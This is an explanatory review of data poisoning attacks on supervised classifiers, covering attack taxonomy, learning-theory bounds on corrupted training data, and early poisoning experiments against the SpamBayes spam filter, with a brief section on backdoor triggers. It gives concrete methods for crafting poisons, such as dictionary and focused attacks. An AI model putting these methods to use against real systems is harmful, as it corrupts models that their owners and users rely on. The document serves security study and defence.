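# Data poisoning attacks in supervised learning: inserting and modifying training inputs

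## How a classifier learns from data, and how the data can be tampered with

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of a machine-learning model's training examples so that the trained model errs in a way the attacker wants. For example, a spammer might send a company carefully worded messages while its spam filter is collecting training data, so that the filter later missorts mail the spammer never touched. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards agency NIST (2025) describes the attacker as someone who controls part of the training data "by either inserting or modifying training samples". Most research on data poisoning concerns supervised learning, particularly image classifiers, according to *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers.

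### Learning from labelled examples

In supervised learning, a developer gathers examples that each pair an input, such as an email or a photograph, with the right answer, called a label, such as "spam" or "dog". A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into a fixed set of labels. To train one, the developer chooses a family of candidate rules for labelling inputs and a loss function, which scores each prediction, usually zero for a correct one and higher for a worse one. Training is then a search for the rule with the lowest average loss on the examples. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) uses the usual name for this search, empirical risk minimisation. If the inputs are pictured as points in a space, the chosen rule divides that space into regions, and the border between regions with different labels is the decision boundary.

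The developer minimizes loss on the training examples in order to get a model that answers correctly on new inputs. To estimate how often it will do so, the developer tries it on a test set, which consists of labelled examples not used in training. The share of these that the model gets wrong is the test error.

Low training loss indicates low test error only under the assumption, stated in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025), that all the labelled examples come independently from one fixed, unknown distribution. The assumption can fail without any attacker. *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* (2024) gives the example of car photographs, which satisfy the assumption if they come from a short period but not if they span several decades, because car models change. *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) called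 the assumption stationarity. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) pointed out that anyone with some control over the training or test data can easily break it, and put learning under a broken assumption at the centre of the whole security problem. Unlike the gradual change in car models, an attacker's changes to the data are chosen to do the most damage to the classifier.

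### Features, and where they come from

A neural network is a stack of layers, each of which transforms the numbers it receives from the layer below. The last layer classifies the input, typically with a linear boundary. The layers beneath it form the feature extractor, which turns an input into a list of numbers called its features. The space of all such lists is the feature space. Two pictures that look nothing alike to a person can be close together in feature space, and the 2018 feature-collision attack depends on this.

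Training from scratch means learning every layer from random starting values, which takes a lot of data. Transfer learning starts from a feature extractor that someone else has trained, and either adds a new last layer or lightly retrains the whole network. This can take very little data. In an example from *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), ResNet-18, a public network with 11.7 million parameters trained on 1.2 million images, turns each picture into 512 numbers without being retrained. A new last layer trained on just 30 images then reaches 98.1% test accuracy. But pretrained features do not suit every task. In *Adaptation of Foundation Models for Medical Image Analysis* (2025), training only a last layer gave the worst result of the strategies compared, 59.5% on a scale where guessing scores 50%.

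Both the small dataset and the borrowed feature extractor help an attacker. One poisoned image among 31 training images is about 3% of the data. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) defends its set-up by arguing that an attacker can plausibly know the victim's feature extractor without knowing anything about the victim's data, because developers so often reuse the same few public networks.

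### One poison, worked through

A simple classifier can sort numbers into class A and class B by averaging the training points in each class and placing the boundary midway between the two averages. If nine class-A points average 0 and nine class-B points average 4, the boundary is 2. Suppose an attacker inserts one point at 20 and labels it A. The ten A points now add up to 20, so their average rises to 2 and the boundary moves to 3. The classifier then misclassifies every B input between 2 and 3 as A. The attacker controls one of the nineteen training points, about 5%, and has not changed any existing example or test input.

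A poison at position $x$ moves A's mean to $x/10$ and the boundary to $2 + x/20$, so a poison further out has a larger effect. More clean data reduces that effect: with 99 class-A points instead of nine, the same poison at 20 shifts the boundary only to 2.1. To get a particular B input at 2.5 misclassified, an attacker needs a poison only slightly beyond 10. But every B input between 2 and 2.5 would be misclassified too, because this classifier has only a single boundary to move. A network with thousands of features has far more freedom to misclassify one input without affecting the others.

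A point at 20 is also conspicuous, and a victim might throw it out. In 2006, Barreno and colleagues analysed a similar learner that screens its data. Their detector treats everything inside a sphere of fixed radius as normal, centres the sphere on the mean of its data, and retrains only on new points that fall inside. The attacker's best move is to place points at the sphere's edge, on the side facing the point they want the detector to wrongly accept, so that the centre shifts towards it over many rounds of retraining. If the detector starts with $N$ honest points and the attacker supplies every later point, moving the centre by $D$ radii takes at least $N(e^{D}-1)$ poisons. Screening therefore doesn't stop the attack, but it makes the number of poisons needed grow exponentially with distance. With 100 honest points, a shift of one radius takes at least 172 poisons and a shift of two takes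 at least 639.

### Inserting, altering and relabelling

Insertion adds new examples without changing existing ones. Modification alters examples that are already in the training set or about to enter it. If the attacker in the worked example had moved one of the nine A points 20 to the right, A's mean would have risen to about 2.2 and the boundary to about 3.1. This is slightly worse for the victim than insertion because it also removes a clean point. Changing only a label has much less effect here, because the attacker is limited to existing inputs. If a B point at 4 is relabeled A, A's mean rises to 0.4, B's stays at 4, and the boundary moves to 2.2.

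Inserting new training samples needs less access than modifying existing ones. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, describe an attacker who sends corrupted samples to a chatbot or spam filter, or leaves them on the web for a data collector to find. They consider modification less realistic because it assumes that the attacker has broken into the victim's database. They make an exception for people who alter their own data before publishing it so that nobody can usefully train on it. Modification is also possible without a break-in when a dataset indexes web addresses, as some very large image datasets do, because whoever owns a domain can change what its addresses deliver. *SAGE* (2026) cites a finding that someone could have controlled 0.01% of such a dataset by buying expired domains.

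Terminology varies between papers. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses "data modification" for attacks that change the input and label together, and also for wholly invented samples, which would count as insertion elsewhere.

An attacker who supplies training inputs may not control their labels. For instance, companies that build malware detectors accept files from anyone but take the labels from antivirus software, so an attacker can submit a file but can't choose its label. NIST uses this case to motivate clean-label attacks, in which every poison has the label an honest observer would give it. The point at 20 is not a clean-label poison, because an honest observer would label it B. Without the clean-label restriction, targeted poisoning is almost trivial because, as Shafahi and colleagues note, the attacker can insert the target itself with the wrong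 label and let the model memorise it. Research on targeted attacks has therefore mostly dealt with clean labels.

### Sorting the attacks

In 2006, Barreno and colleagues classified attacks along three axes, and later work builds on their classification. Their running example was an intrusion detector, software that watches network traffic for break-ins.

- **Influence.** A causative attack alters training through the training data. An exploratory attack leaves training alone and probes or exploits the finished model.
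- **Security violation.** An integrity attack gets something harmful accepted as harmless. An availability attack produces so many errors that the system becomes unusable.
- **Specificity.** A targeted attack concerns one input or a small set. An indiscriminate attack has a looser goal, such as getting any intrusion at all past the detector.

The 2010 paper filled in the scheme with attacks on a spam filter:

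| | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| **Causative** | Send harmless messages built from the words of a coming spam, so that the filter learns to pass it | Send spam padded with ordinary words, so that the filter learns to block legitimate mail |
| **Exploratory** | Disguise a spam so that it slips past the filter as it stands | Flood somebody's inbox |

Each cell has a targeted and an indiscriminate version, which makes eight classes. For the top left cell, Barreno and colleagues imagine a spammer who wants to send the sales pitch "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" The spammer could first send "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" A filter that only counts words cannot tell the two apart, and if it retrains on the innocent message, it will tend to let the pitch through. The meaning of availability also narrowed, from errors of both kinds in the 2006 paper to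 mainly the blocking of legitimate input in the 2010 paper.

Later writers have combined two of the axes. Cinà and colleagues treat indiscriminate poisoning as the availability attack and targeted poisoning as the integrity attack, and NIST does much the same. This suits image classification, where no class is "harmful" and an attacker either reduces accuracy in general or flips a few chosen predictions. But it leaves out the attacker who wants an intrusion to get through and does not care which one, a case that was important in the 2006 paper.

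Researchers also classify attacks by what the attacker knows. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) divides this knowledge into the training data, the features, the learning algorithm and the trained parameters. A white-box attacker knows all four. Few real attackers would, but the assumption lets researchers measure the worst case. A black-box attacker lacks this knowledge, though Biggio and Roli object to calling this zero knowledge, because anyone attacking a classifier of animals knows that its training set contains pictures of animals. In most black-box poisoning, the attacker collects similar data, trains a surrogate model on it, designs poisons against the surrogate and hopes that they also work on the real model. Cinà and colleagues add knowledge of the test inputs, because some attacks work only on the exact input the attacker designed them for.

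### The attacker's problem in symbols

An attacker who wants the best possible poisons has to anticipate how the victim will train on them. Lu and colleagues write the indiscriminate version as

$$\max_{D_p}\; L(D_v, w_*) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w_* \in \arg\min_{w}\; L(D_{tr} \cup D_p,\, w).$$

Here $D_{tr}$ is the clean training set, $D_p$ the set of poisons, $D_v$ a set of clean examples on which the attacker measures the damage, $w$ the model's adjustable parameters and $L$ the loss. The right-hand part describes the victim, who combines $D_{tr}$ and $D_p$ and picks the parameters $w_*$ that minimise the loss on the combined data. The left-hand part describes the attacker, who chooses the poisons to maximise the resulting model's loss on $D_v$. This is called a bilevel problem because one optimisation is nested inside the other. Economists call this structure a Stackelberg game,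 in which a leader moves first and a follower responds.

The attacker usually faces two limits. The budget caps the number of poisons, which Lu and colleagues set as a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the size of the training set. A perturbation bound may cap how far each poison can differ from an ordinary example. In a targeted attack, the outer goal is instead to make the loss small on the target paired with the wrong label. The attacker may add a second term that keeps the loss on other clean inputs small too, to avoid detection.

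Poisoning the one-number classifier is a bilevel problem that can be solved by hand. The victim's minimisation consists of taking the two averages, because a mean is the value with the smallest total squared distance to its points. This puts the boundary at $2 + x/20$, so the attacker knows that raising $x$ by 1 moves the boundary by 1/20. Neural networks have no such formula. To improve a poison step by step, the attacker needs to know how a slight change to the poison would shift the trained parameters, and computing this directly means differentiating through the entire training run. The 2012 attack on support vector machines could compute this shift exactly. For deep networks, *MetaPoison* (2020) and *Witches' Brew* (2020) approximate the bilevel problem, and feature collision avoids it.

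### Evasion and backdoors

Poisoning differs from evasion, the better-known attack in which someone alters an input at test time and leaves the model unchanged. For example, if the boundary is at 2, an attacker could evade the classifier by moving a B input from 2.1 to 1.9. Evasion requires control of the input being classified, which attackers do not always have. In an example from Shafahi and colleagues, a retailer wants a competitor's emails to be marked as spam. The retailer cannot edit those emails but can get messages into the filter's training data by writing to people at the victim organisation. Evading face recognition at a staffed security desk is also difficult, because the guard would notice odd glasses or a mask. Poisoning also lasts longer, since the model keeps its error until somebody retrains it on clean data, whereas an evasive input affects only one prediction.

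A backdoor attack tampers with both training data and test inputs. The attacker plants training examples that carry a distinctive mark, called the trigger, and a chosen label. The model learns to associate the trigger with that label, and at test time the attacker adds the trigger to any input they want misclassified. According to NIST, backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training and test data. Many authors classify them as poisoning, and the training half of the attack clearly is. But we can infer little about targeted poisoning from results on backdoors, because a backdoor attacker can repeat the same strong signal in every poisoned example and again at test time, whereas a targeted poisoner has to change the model's prediction on an unmodified input.

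### What kinds of evidence there are

Different kinds of study support different conclusions about poisoning. A theorem covers every attack that fits its assumptions, including attacks nobody has thought of, but it applies to a real system only as far as that system meets the assumptions. In a controlled experiment, researchers poison a dataset and train the victim model themselves. This can prove that an attack works at a given budget and level of knowledge, but not how much damage a better attack could do. Standardised retests run several attacks under the same conditions. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) reports that many attacks proved weaker than advertised when the victim's network or training settings differed from those in the original paper, even with white-box knowledge. Testing a defence shows whether it stops the attacks its designers tried. Only a certified defence,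 which comes with a proof, guarantees more than that, and the guarantee holds only within a stated budget. Observations of real datasets and organisations can establish that an attacker could have tampered with the data, or that practitioners worry about poisoning. To show that poisoning caused a deployed model to fail, someone would have to find the poisons and trace the error back to them.

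## What theory proves about learning from corrupted examples

Mathematical work on hostile training data goes back to 1985, about two decades before the first attacks on spam filters. It uses the probably approximately correct (PAC) model, which Leslie Valiant had introduced a year earlier. In this model, an unknown rule gives every input its correct label, and the learner has a class of candidate rules that includes it. The learner receives random labelled examples and, for every possible distribution of inputs, must with high probability output a rule whose error is at most a chosen $\varepsilon$ (here an error rate, not a budget).

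### Malicious noise

In Valiant's 1985 model, each example the learner requests is uncorrupted with probability $1-\eta$, and with probability $\eta$ an adversary supplies any input with any label. Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, gave this adversary unlimited computing power and full knowledge of the true rule, the input distribution and the learner's internal state. They proved that no learner can guarantee error $\varepsilon$ once $\eta$ reaches $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$. Equivalently, for a given $\eta$, no learner can guarantee an error below $\eta/(1-\eta)$.

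In the proof, the adversary makes the data look the same under two different rules, either of which could be true. In a simplified version, suppose the rules differ on a single input, $x^*$, which rule 1 labels A and rule 2 labels B, and suppose $x^*$ makes up one in 19 of the honest inputs. The learner collects 2,000 examples, and the adversary controls 5% of them, or 100. Of the 1,900 honest examples, about 100 show $x^*$. If rule 1 is true, these are all labelled A, and the adversary uses all 100 of its examples to show $x^*$ labelled B. If rule 2 is true, it does the reverse. Either way, the learner sees $x^*$ with each label about 100 times, and collecting more data doesn't help because the proportions stay the same. Whichever label the learner chooses is wrong under one of the two rules, and its error is then 1/19, or about 5.3%. If the adversary controls more examples than it needs,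 it can leave some of them honest.

Malicious noise is close to what this report calls insertion, because the clean examples that go missing are chosen at random. Lu and colleagues measure budgets relative to the clean data. By that measure, the 100 poisons come to 100/1,900, which is exactly the error floor.

Random label flips do much less harm. Learners for many classes of rules can still reach any desired accuracy as long as fewer than half the labels flip, because the correct label stays in the majority at every input. But a learner trained on examples of only one class tolerates less noise. For rules that require a combination of yes-or-no features, Kearns and Li showed that a learner using only positive examples can tolerate a noise rate of at most $\varepsilon/(n-1)$, where $\varepsilon$ is the target error and $n$ is the number of features. With 100 features and a target error of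 10%, that is about 0.1%.

### Nasty noise

Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz (1999), in *PAC Learning with Nasty Noise*, studied a stronger adversary that sees the whole sample, chooses which examples to replace, and replaces them with anything it likes. The number it may replace is random, averaging a fraction $\eta$ of the sample. This models an attacker who can read and edit the victim's database. Bshouty and colleagues proved that no learner can guarantee an error below $2\eta$ against this adversary, which is 10% when $\eta$ is 5%.

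To see why the choice matters, let $x^*$ now make up 10% of inputs, so that it appears in 200 of the 2,000 examples, all correctly labelled A. A nasty adversary relabels 100 of them as B, which leaves a tie. Each change removes a correct label and adds a wrong one, so it reduces the majority by two. A malicious adversary with the same budget would leave about 190 correct labels and 100 wrong ones, so a learner that followed the majority would label $x^*$ correctly.

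Both floors assume that the learner gives each input one fixed answer. A learner that tossed a coin on $x^*$ would be wrong half the time under each rule, instead of all the time under one of them. Blanc (2026), in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error*, worked out exactly how much this helps. These are the best guarantees at $\eta = 5\%$:

| | Fixed answers | Randomised answers |
|---|---|---|
| **Malicious noise** | 5.3% | 2.6% |
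| **Nasty noise** | 10% | 7.5%, or 5% if the learner knows the input distribution |

The fixed-answer floors also hold only when the data contains a "heavy" input like $x^*$ that appears repeatedly. Blanc showed that without heavy inputs, a learner can convert randomised answers into fixed ones with little added error, so the lower floors apply to both kinds of answer. Photographs rarely repeat exactly, so the right-hand column is probably more relevant for image classifiers.

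### Is nasty noise really harder?

The gap between 5.3% and 10% is only a constant factor, and a learner with unlimited computing time can learn the same classes under either kind of noise. In *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025) showed that when the learner must run in polynomial time, how the two kinds compare depends on whether it must handle every input distribution or only one.

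If a learner must work for every input distribution, nasty noise is essentially no harder than malicious noise. An efficient learner for malicious noise can be converted into an efficient learner for nasty noise at the same noise rate. According to the theorem's informal statement, the conversion raises the error by a relative 1%. This cannot hold near the lowest achievable errors, because at a noise rate of $\eta = 5\%$, a learner with 5.3% error under malicious noise would then beat the 10% limit for nasty noise. Blanc's later account gives an increase that is consistent with that limit. An error of $\tau$ becomes about $\tau(1-\eta)+\eta$, which turns 5.3% into 10%.

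For a single known distribution, the gap between malicious and nasty noise can be arbitrarily large. Assuming that one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert), Blanc and colleagues built classes of rules that an efficient learner can learn under malicious noise at some rate $\eta$. Under nasty noise at a thousandth of that rate, no efficient learner gets even 51% of answers right. The learner for malicious noise exploits contradictions. If the same input appears with both labels, the adversary must have supplied at least one of them, which reveals something about its behaviour. A nasty adversary can avoid this by overwriting the honest copy. For learners that ignore contradictory pairs, the gap shrinks to a factor of about two in the noise rate.

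These classes are artificial, and so is the input $x^*$ in the proofs of the lower bounds. An impossibility theorem of this kind shows only that some adversary can do the stated damage on some problem. It doesn't show that a spam filter trained on 5% poisoned mail will misjudge 10% of messages, or that a spammer could work out which messages to send. The worst data are obvious in the example, but finding them for a neural network is a hard optimisation problem, and even then some outcomes may be impossible (Lu and colleagues later bounded which model parameters an attacker with a given budget can reach). Guarantees for the learner carry over better to practice, because they also hold against adversaries who can't find the worst data.

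### When every poison has a correct label

In both noise models the adversary can mislabel examples. *Learning under p-Tampering Attacks*, by Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, studies an adversary who must label them correctly, which makes its model a theoretical counterpart of clean-label poisoning. In p-tampering, the adversary gets an independent chance, with probability $p$, to replace each example with a correctly labelled one that could have come from the honest distribution.

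Such an attacker can still make a chosen test input more likely to go wrong. Let $\mu$ be the probability that a model trained on clean data misclassifies the target. For a learner with no randomness of its own, the attack raises this to at least

$$\frac{\mu}{1-p(1-\mu)}.$$

With $p = 5\%$, the probability of the attacker's desired mistake rises from 20% to 20.8%. If $\mu$ is zero, the formula guarantees no increase. The increase is small, but the theorem comes with an explicit attack that works on any learner. Whenever the attacker may replace an example, they estimate how often training would produce the desired mistake if that example stayed and the rest of the data were not tampered with. The lower the estimate, the more likely they are to discard the example and draw another. The attack runs in polynomial time, though the estimates require simulating the victim's training many times.

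For average error, Mahloujifar and colleagues proved that p-tampering essentially never prevents PAC learning when a perfect rule exists. The untouched examples are a fair sample and rule out every bad rule, while the poisoned examples are correctly labelled and so never count against the right one. This protection can fail if the attacker chooses which examples to replace, even if every label remains correct. If $x^*$ makes up 5% of the sample, an attacker with a 5% budget can replace every copy of it, leaving the learner with no evidence about $x^*$.

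### From average error to one target

A limit on average error gives little protection to any particular input. On a test set of 10,000, flipping one prediction changes the error by 0.01 percentage points. The noise models also assume that the adversary corrupts the data before a random test input arrives, whereas a targeted attacker knows the test input beforehand and can prepare a different set of poisons for each input.

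Suppose inputs come in 20 equally common kinds, nothing about one kind helps with another, and the learner takes a majority vote within each. A sample of 2,000 has 100 examples of each kind, and relabelling about 50 of them overturns the vote. A nasty adversary with 100 alterations can overturn about two kinds, so the average error stays near 10%. But a targeted attacker needs to overturn only the target's kind, and 100 alterations are enough to do that for any of the 20, so every individual prediction is vulnerable.

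Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues (2022) proved a general version of this result in *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning*. When a perfect rule exists, the lowest error that a learner can guarantee on a target known to the attacker is proportional to $d\eta$, where $\eta$ is the attacker's budget and $d$ is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the candidate rules can label in every possible combination. In the example, $d$ is 20 and $\eta$ is 1/20, so $d\eta$ is 1. A linear classifier on the 512 features of ResNet-18 has a VC dimension of 513, so a budget of around 0.2% could be enough to remove any guarantee, up to a constant factor. This again assumes the worst distribution, and the error on real image features may be much lower.

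The guarantees are weaker when no rule is perfect. Consider an input whose label is close to a coin flip. A learner without randomness must switch its answer from B to A at some count of A's. If honest samples usually land near that count, an attacker who knows the target's label can change enough data to push the count to the wrong side. Hanneke and colleagues showed that an attacker can force any such learner to at least twice the error of the best rule this way, which for a near-fair coin means being wrong almost every time. Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025), in *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning*, proved that a learner can avoid this by using randomness. Their method picks a rule at random, strongly favouring those with few mistakes on the data, so a small change to the data changes the odds only slightly. The error above that of the best rule is then about $\sqrt{d\eta}$,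 ignoring logarithmic factors, and no method does better. At $d = 1$ and $\eta = 1\%$ that is on the order of 10%, compared with 1% when a perfect rule exists. The guarantee can hold even if the attacker sees the learner's random bits in advance.

### The lethal dose conjecture

The VC dimension describes a whole class of rules, but some inputs are easier to classify correctly than others. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) proposed a measure for each input separately. For an input $x_0$ whose most likely label is $y_0$, let $n$ be the smallest number of clean examples from which some plausible learner predicts $y_0$ with at least a fixed probability $\tau$. "Plausible" excludes learners that ignore their data and always answer $y_0$. The conjecture is that for any training set of size $N$ and any plausible learner, an attacker can lower the probability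 of predicting $y_0$ to chance level or below by inserting and removing, on average, at most $\Theta(1/n)\cdot N$ examples, where $\Theta$ hides a constant factor.

Under the conjecture, if an input takes 1,000 clean examples to learn, poisoning on the order of 50 examples in a training set of 50,000 should defeat any learner. Collecting more data raises the number of poisoned examples needed but not their share of the training set. The intuition is that if one example in $n$ is poisoned, a random batch of $n$ will typically contain a poisoned one. The conjecture assumes the attacker knows the distribution of clean data, which a real attacker could only estimate.

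Wang and colleagues proved the conjecture in three settings. In the first, each label must be memorised separately, as with the 20 kinds above. In the second, the learner already knows which inputs belong together and only has to match groups to labels. In the third, classes form round Gaussian clouds of equal spread. The general conjecture was still unproved when *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) discussed it. If it is true, a known type of certified defence that takes a vote among models trained on separate parts of the data is within a constant factor of the best possible.

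The 2023 paper also warns against applying the conjecture to indiscriminate attacks, because poisons that flip the prediction for one input may not affect another. About 50 alterations defeat any one of the 20 kinds, but defeating all of them takes about 1,000.

### Counting label changes for linear classifiers

In *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) tried to compute robustness for a particular dataset and target, which none of the results above does. Their attacker can change training labels but not inputs, and knows only that the victim uses a linear classifier. They define robustness as the smallest number of label changes after which some linear classifier fits all the training labels and gives the target the label the attacker wants.

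They proved that deciding whether this number lies below a given threshold is NP-complete, even for linear classifiers, so there is probably no method that computes it quickly on every dataset. An attacker looking for the cheapest set of changes faces the same obstacle. The researchers therefore bracket the number from both sides:

- For a lower bound, they split the data into small parts, solve each part exactly and add up the results. This works because any successful set of changes must also be enough within every part.
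- For an upper bound, they add many copies of the target with the wrong label, train a classifier, and count how many original examples it gets wrong. Relabelling those examples makes the data fit the classifier.

On 15 public datasets, the average upper bound ranged from under 1% of training labels, for telling handwritten 0s from 4s, to nearly a third, for a set of loan records. In one case, changing two of 1,404 training labels was enough for a linear classifier to fit the data and classify a 0 as a 4. The lower bounds were much weaker. On the census data, the median lower bound was zero, though the bound exceeded 500 labels for 5% of test points.

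Neither bound is a reliable guide to what a real victim's classifier would do. The definition requires only that a suitable classifier exists, and training may well produce a different one. When Gupta and colleagues changed the labels and trained on the result, the target got the desired label more than 90% of the time on eight datasets. The success rate was only 17% to 55% on the five datasets with the lowest upper bounds, which were around 4% of labels or fewer. The lower bound covers only victims whose classifier fits every poisoned label. Ordinary training tolerates some mistakes, so an attack may need fewer changes than the lower bound. On the loan records, the lower bound averaged 111 labels, while an older method that uses the victim's loss function needed an average of 42 on the 60% of targets for which it found an attack.

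## Early experiments on spam filters and intrusion detectors

The lower bounds on error do not show whether anyone can find damaging data for a program people use. Between 2004 and 2010 researchers looked for such data, mostly for security software, which has to keep retraining on material its opponents send. They designed their attacks by hand, studying how an algorithm learned and working out what would mislead it. The best-known target was SpamBayes, a free spam filter with more than 700,000 downloads. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008) attacked it in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*. BogoFilter and one component of SpamAssassin use much the same learning algorithm.

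### The contamination assumption

Nelson and colleagues assume that the attacker can get messages into the filter's training data, which they call the contamination assumption. Under two further restrictions, the attacker writes the body of each message but not its header, and every attack message is labeled "spam" in training.

In their scenario, an organisation retrains SpamBayes about once a week on everyone's mail, so anything the attacker sends ends up in the training set. Staff who label the training mail by hand will still label the attack messages as spam, because the messages are spam. If the organisation retrains only on the filter's mistakes, the attacker has to write messages that the current filter gets wrong, which may also be possible. Barreno (2008), in *Evaluating the Security of Machine Learning Algorithms*, thought it unrealistic to expect users to delete the attack messages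 before training, because few could tell which spam would harm the filter.

These attacks therefore insert correctly labeled emails, and were later called clean-label attacks. The spam label also limits what the attacker can do. Training on more spam can make words look more suspicious, so the natural aim is to get legitimate mail (ham) blocked. A spammer gains from this if users get tired of searching the spam folder for real mail and turn the filter off. A company bidding for a contract might want to block only its competitors' bids.

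### How SpamBayes scores a message

SpamBayes gives each word, or token, a score between 0 (ham) and 1 (spam). Let $N_S$ and $N_H$ be the numbers of spam and ham messages in the training set, and $N_S(w)$ and $N_H(w)$ the numbers of each that contain the word $w$. The raw score is

$$P_S(w) = \frac{N_S(w)/N_S}{N_S(w)/N_S + N_H(w)/N_H}.$$

SpamBayes scores each word by comparing how often it appears in spam and in ham (legitimate email). It then moves the score towards a preset value, strongly for words that were rare in its training emails and hardly at all for frequent ones.

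Suppose the training set has 5,000 spam and 5,000 ham messages, and a word appears in 5 of the spam and 50 of the ham. Its raw score is 0.001/(0.001 + 0.01), or about 0.09. The attacker now adds 100 messages that contain the word. It appears in 105 of 5,100 spam messages, and its score rises to about 0.67. The same 100 messages affect other words differently:

| Word | In spam | In ham | Score before | Score after |
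|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare, in the attack | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0.98 |
| Occasional, in the attack | 5 | 50 | 0.09 | 0.67 |
| Common, in the attack | 500 | 2,000 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| Occasional, not in the attack | 5 | 50 | 0.091 | 0.089 |

Rare words are the easiest to corrupt, but Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011) point out in *Adversarial Machine Learning* that these words are also the least likely to appear in the mail the attacker wants blocked.

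To classify a message, SpamBayes uses up to 150 of its words with the most extreme scores, ignoring words that score between 0.4 and 0.6. It combines the scores with Fisher's method, a statistical test for pooling independent evidence. The test gives one number for the evidence of spam, $H$, and one for ham, $S$, and the message score is $(1 + H - S)/2$. By default, SpamBayes labels a message ham if the score is at most 0.15, spam if it is above 0.9, and "unsure" otherwise. Nelson and colleagues treat ham marked unsure as nearly as bad as ham marked spam, because the user still has to look for it.

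### Why the attacker adds every word

The attacker wants the next legitimate message to get a high score but may not know what it will contain. Nelson and colleagues represent the attacker's knowledge as the probability that each word will appear in that message, and look for the attack message that maximises the expected score. Their solution relies on two properties of SpamBayes. Adding a word to an attack message doesn't change the score of any other word, and raising a word's score never lowers the score of a message that contains it. Adding words to the attack message therefore never lowers the expected score.

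An attacker who knows nothing about the victim's mail should include every possible word in the attack messages. The dictionary attack approximates this by putting a whole dictionary in each message. An attacker who knows the target message needs only the words in it, because other words won't affect its score. This focused attack can use much shorter messages, and the 2006 taxonomy classifies it as a targeted availability attack.

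### What happened to the filter

Nelson and colleagues used the TREC 2005 spam corpus, which contains 92,189 messages and combines real email from Enron with added spam. They tested the dictionary attack on 10,000 of these messages, half of them spam, using ten-fold cross-validation. They split the messages into ten parts, trained the filter on nine parts plus the attack messages, measured its errors on the tenth, and repeated this until every part had been the test set.

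Nelson and colleagues tested two real word lists and a simulated ideal attack containing every possible word. With 101 attack messages, 1% of the training set, a list of the 90,000 most common words from Usenet discussion groups caused the filter to misclassify 36% of legitimate email. A standard English dictionary of 98,568 words did less damage because it lacked the slang and misspellings that people use in email. The ideal attack soon made the filter mark all legitimate email as spam. Nelson and colleagues judged that at 1%, most users would gain nothing from keeping the filter under any of the three attacks. Barreno varied the size of the training set and the proportion of spam in it, and found that neither made much difference.

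The 1% figure counts messages, and the attack messages are very long. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that 204 attack messages (2% of the total) contain 6.4 times as many tokens as the entire original dataset when built from the Usenet list, and 7 times as many when built from the dictionary. The attacker has therefore supplied more than 85% of the training tokens. Mason (2008), a SpamAssassin developer, raised the question of size in *interesting paper*, a post to the SpamBayes mailing list, and suggested limiting how many tokens the filter learns from each message. Such a limit could force the attacker to send far more messages. If the filter used only 1,000 words per message, an attacker would need 90 messages to include each of the 90,000 Usenet words once, and 9,000 to include each word 100 times.

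Nelson and colleagues tested the focused attack on inboxes of 5,000 messages, with 20 legitimate messages picked at random as targets. They simulated an attacker who guesses each word of the target correctly with a fixed probability and sends 300 messages containing the correct guesses. When the attacker guessed 30% of the words, the classification changed for 60% of the targets. The size of the attack is uncertain because the paper describes the 300 messages as 16% of the original training set, but 300 is 6% of 5,000. With only 20 targets, the result is also consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 40% to 80%.

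Another result changed a great deal when the experiment was repeated. The 2008 paper reports that the filter misclassified the target message 32% of the time when the attacker sent 100 messages, the inbox held 5,000, and the attacker had guessed half the target's words. Barreno's thesis, which used 200 runs, reports nearly 100% for the same setup. Both results show that an attacker who knows only part of a message can block it, but neither figure reliably estimates how often this happens.

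The experiments used a filtering algorithm that was in real use, but the researchers assembled and poisoned the inboxes and retrained the filter themselves. They didn't test whether a mail server would accept a message containing a dictionary, or whether anyone would remove it before training. Barreno also expected a smaller effect on SpamAssassin, which combines the learned scores with other checks. Nelson and colleagues proposed a defence, RONI, that measures each message's effect on accuracy before adding it to the training set. It caught the dictionary messages but not the focused ones.

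### Did spammers do this?

Filter developers argued for years about "Bayesian poisoning". In February 2006 Graham-Cumming, in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, observed that developers' opinions matched the kind of filter they made. Postini and Cloudmark, which sold non-Bayesian filters, said poisoning worked, while Process Software and the programmer Paul Graham, whose filters were Bayesian, said it had little effect.

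They also used one name for both evasion and poisoning. Adding innocent words to a sales pitch to get it delivered is evasion. It becomes poisoning if the user reports the message as spam and the retrained filter starts to treat the innocent words as suspicious. Most of the studies that Graham-Cumming reviewed were about evasion. The exception was a 2004 report by Stern, Mason and Shepherd, who added common English words to the spam used for training and testing. In their two tests, the share of blocked messages that were spam fell from 84% to 67% and from 94% to 84%.

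Graham-Cumming also tried his own poisoning attack, which aimed to get spam delivered. He sent spam messages, each containing a single nonsense word such as HLAHEJGE, to a filter that retrained on everything it received, using its own labels. Each new message increased the total amount of spam without repeating any real spam word, so every real spam word came to look less typical of spam. The attack worked, but it took 341,700 extra messages to get 101 of 3,417 real spams through, or about 3,400 for each spam delivered. He concluded that Bayesian poisoning was real, "but either impractical or defeatable".

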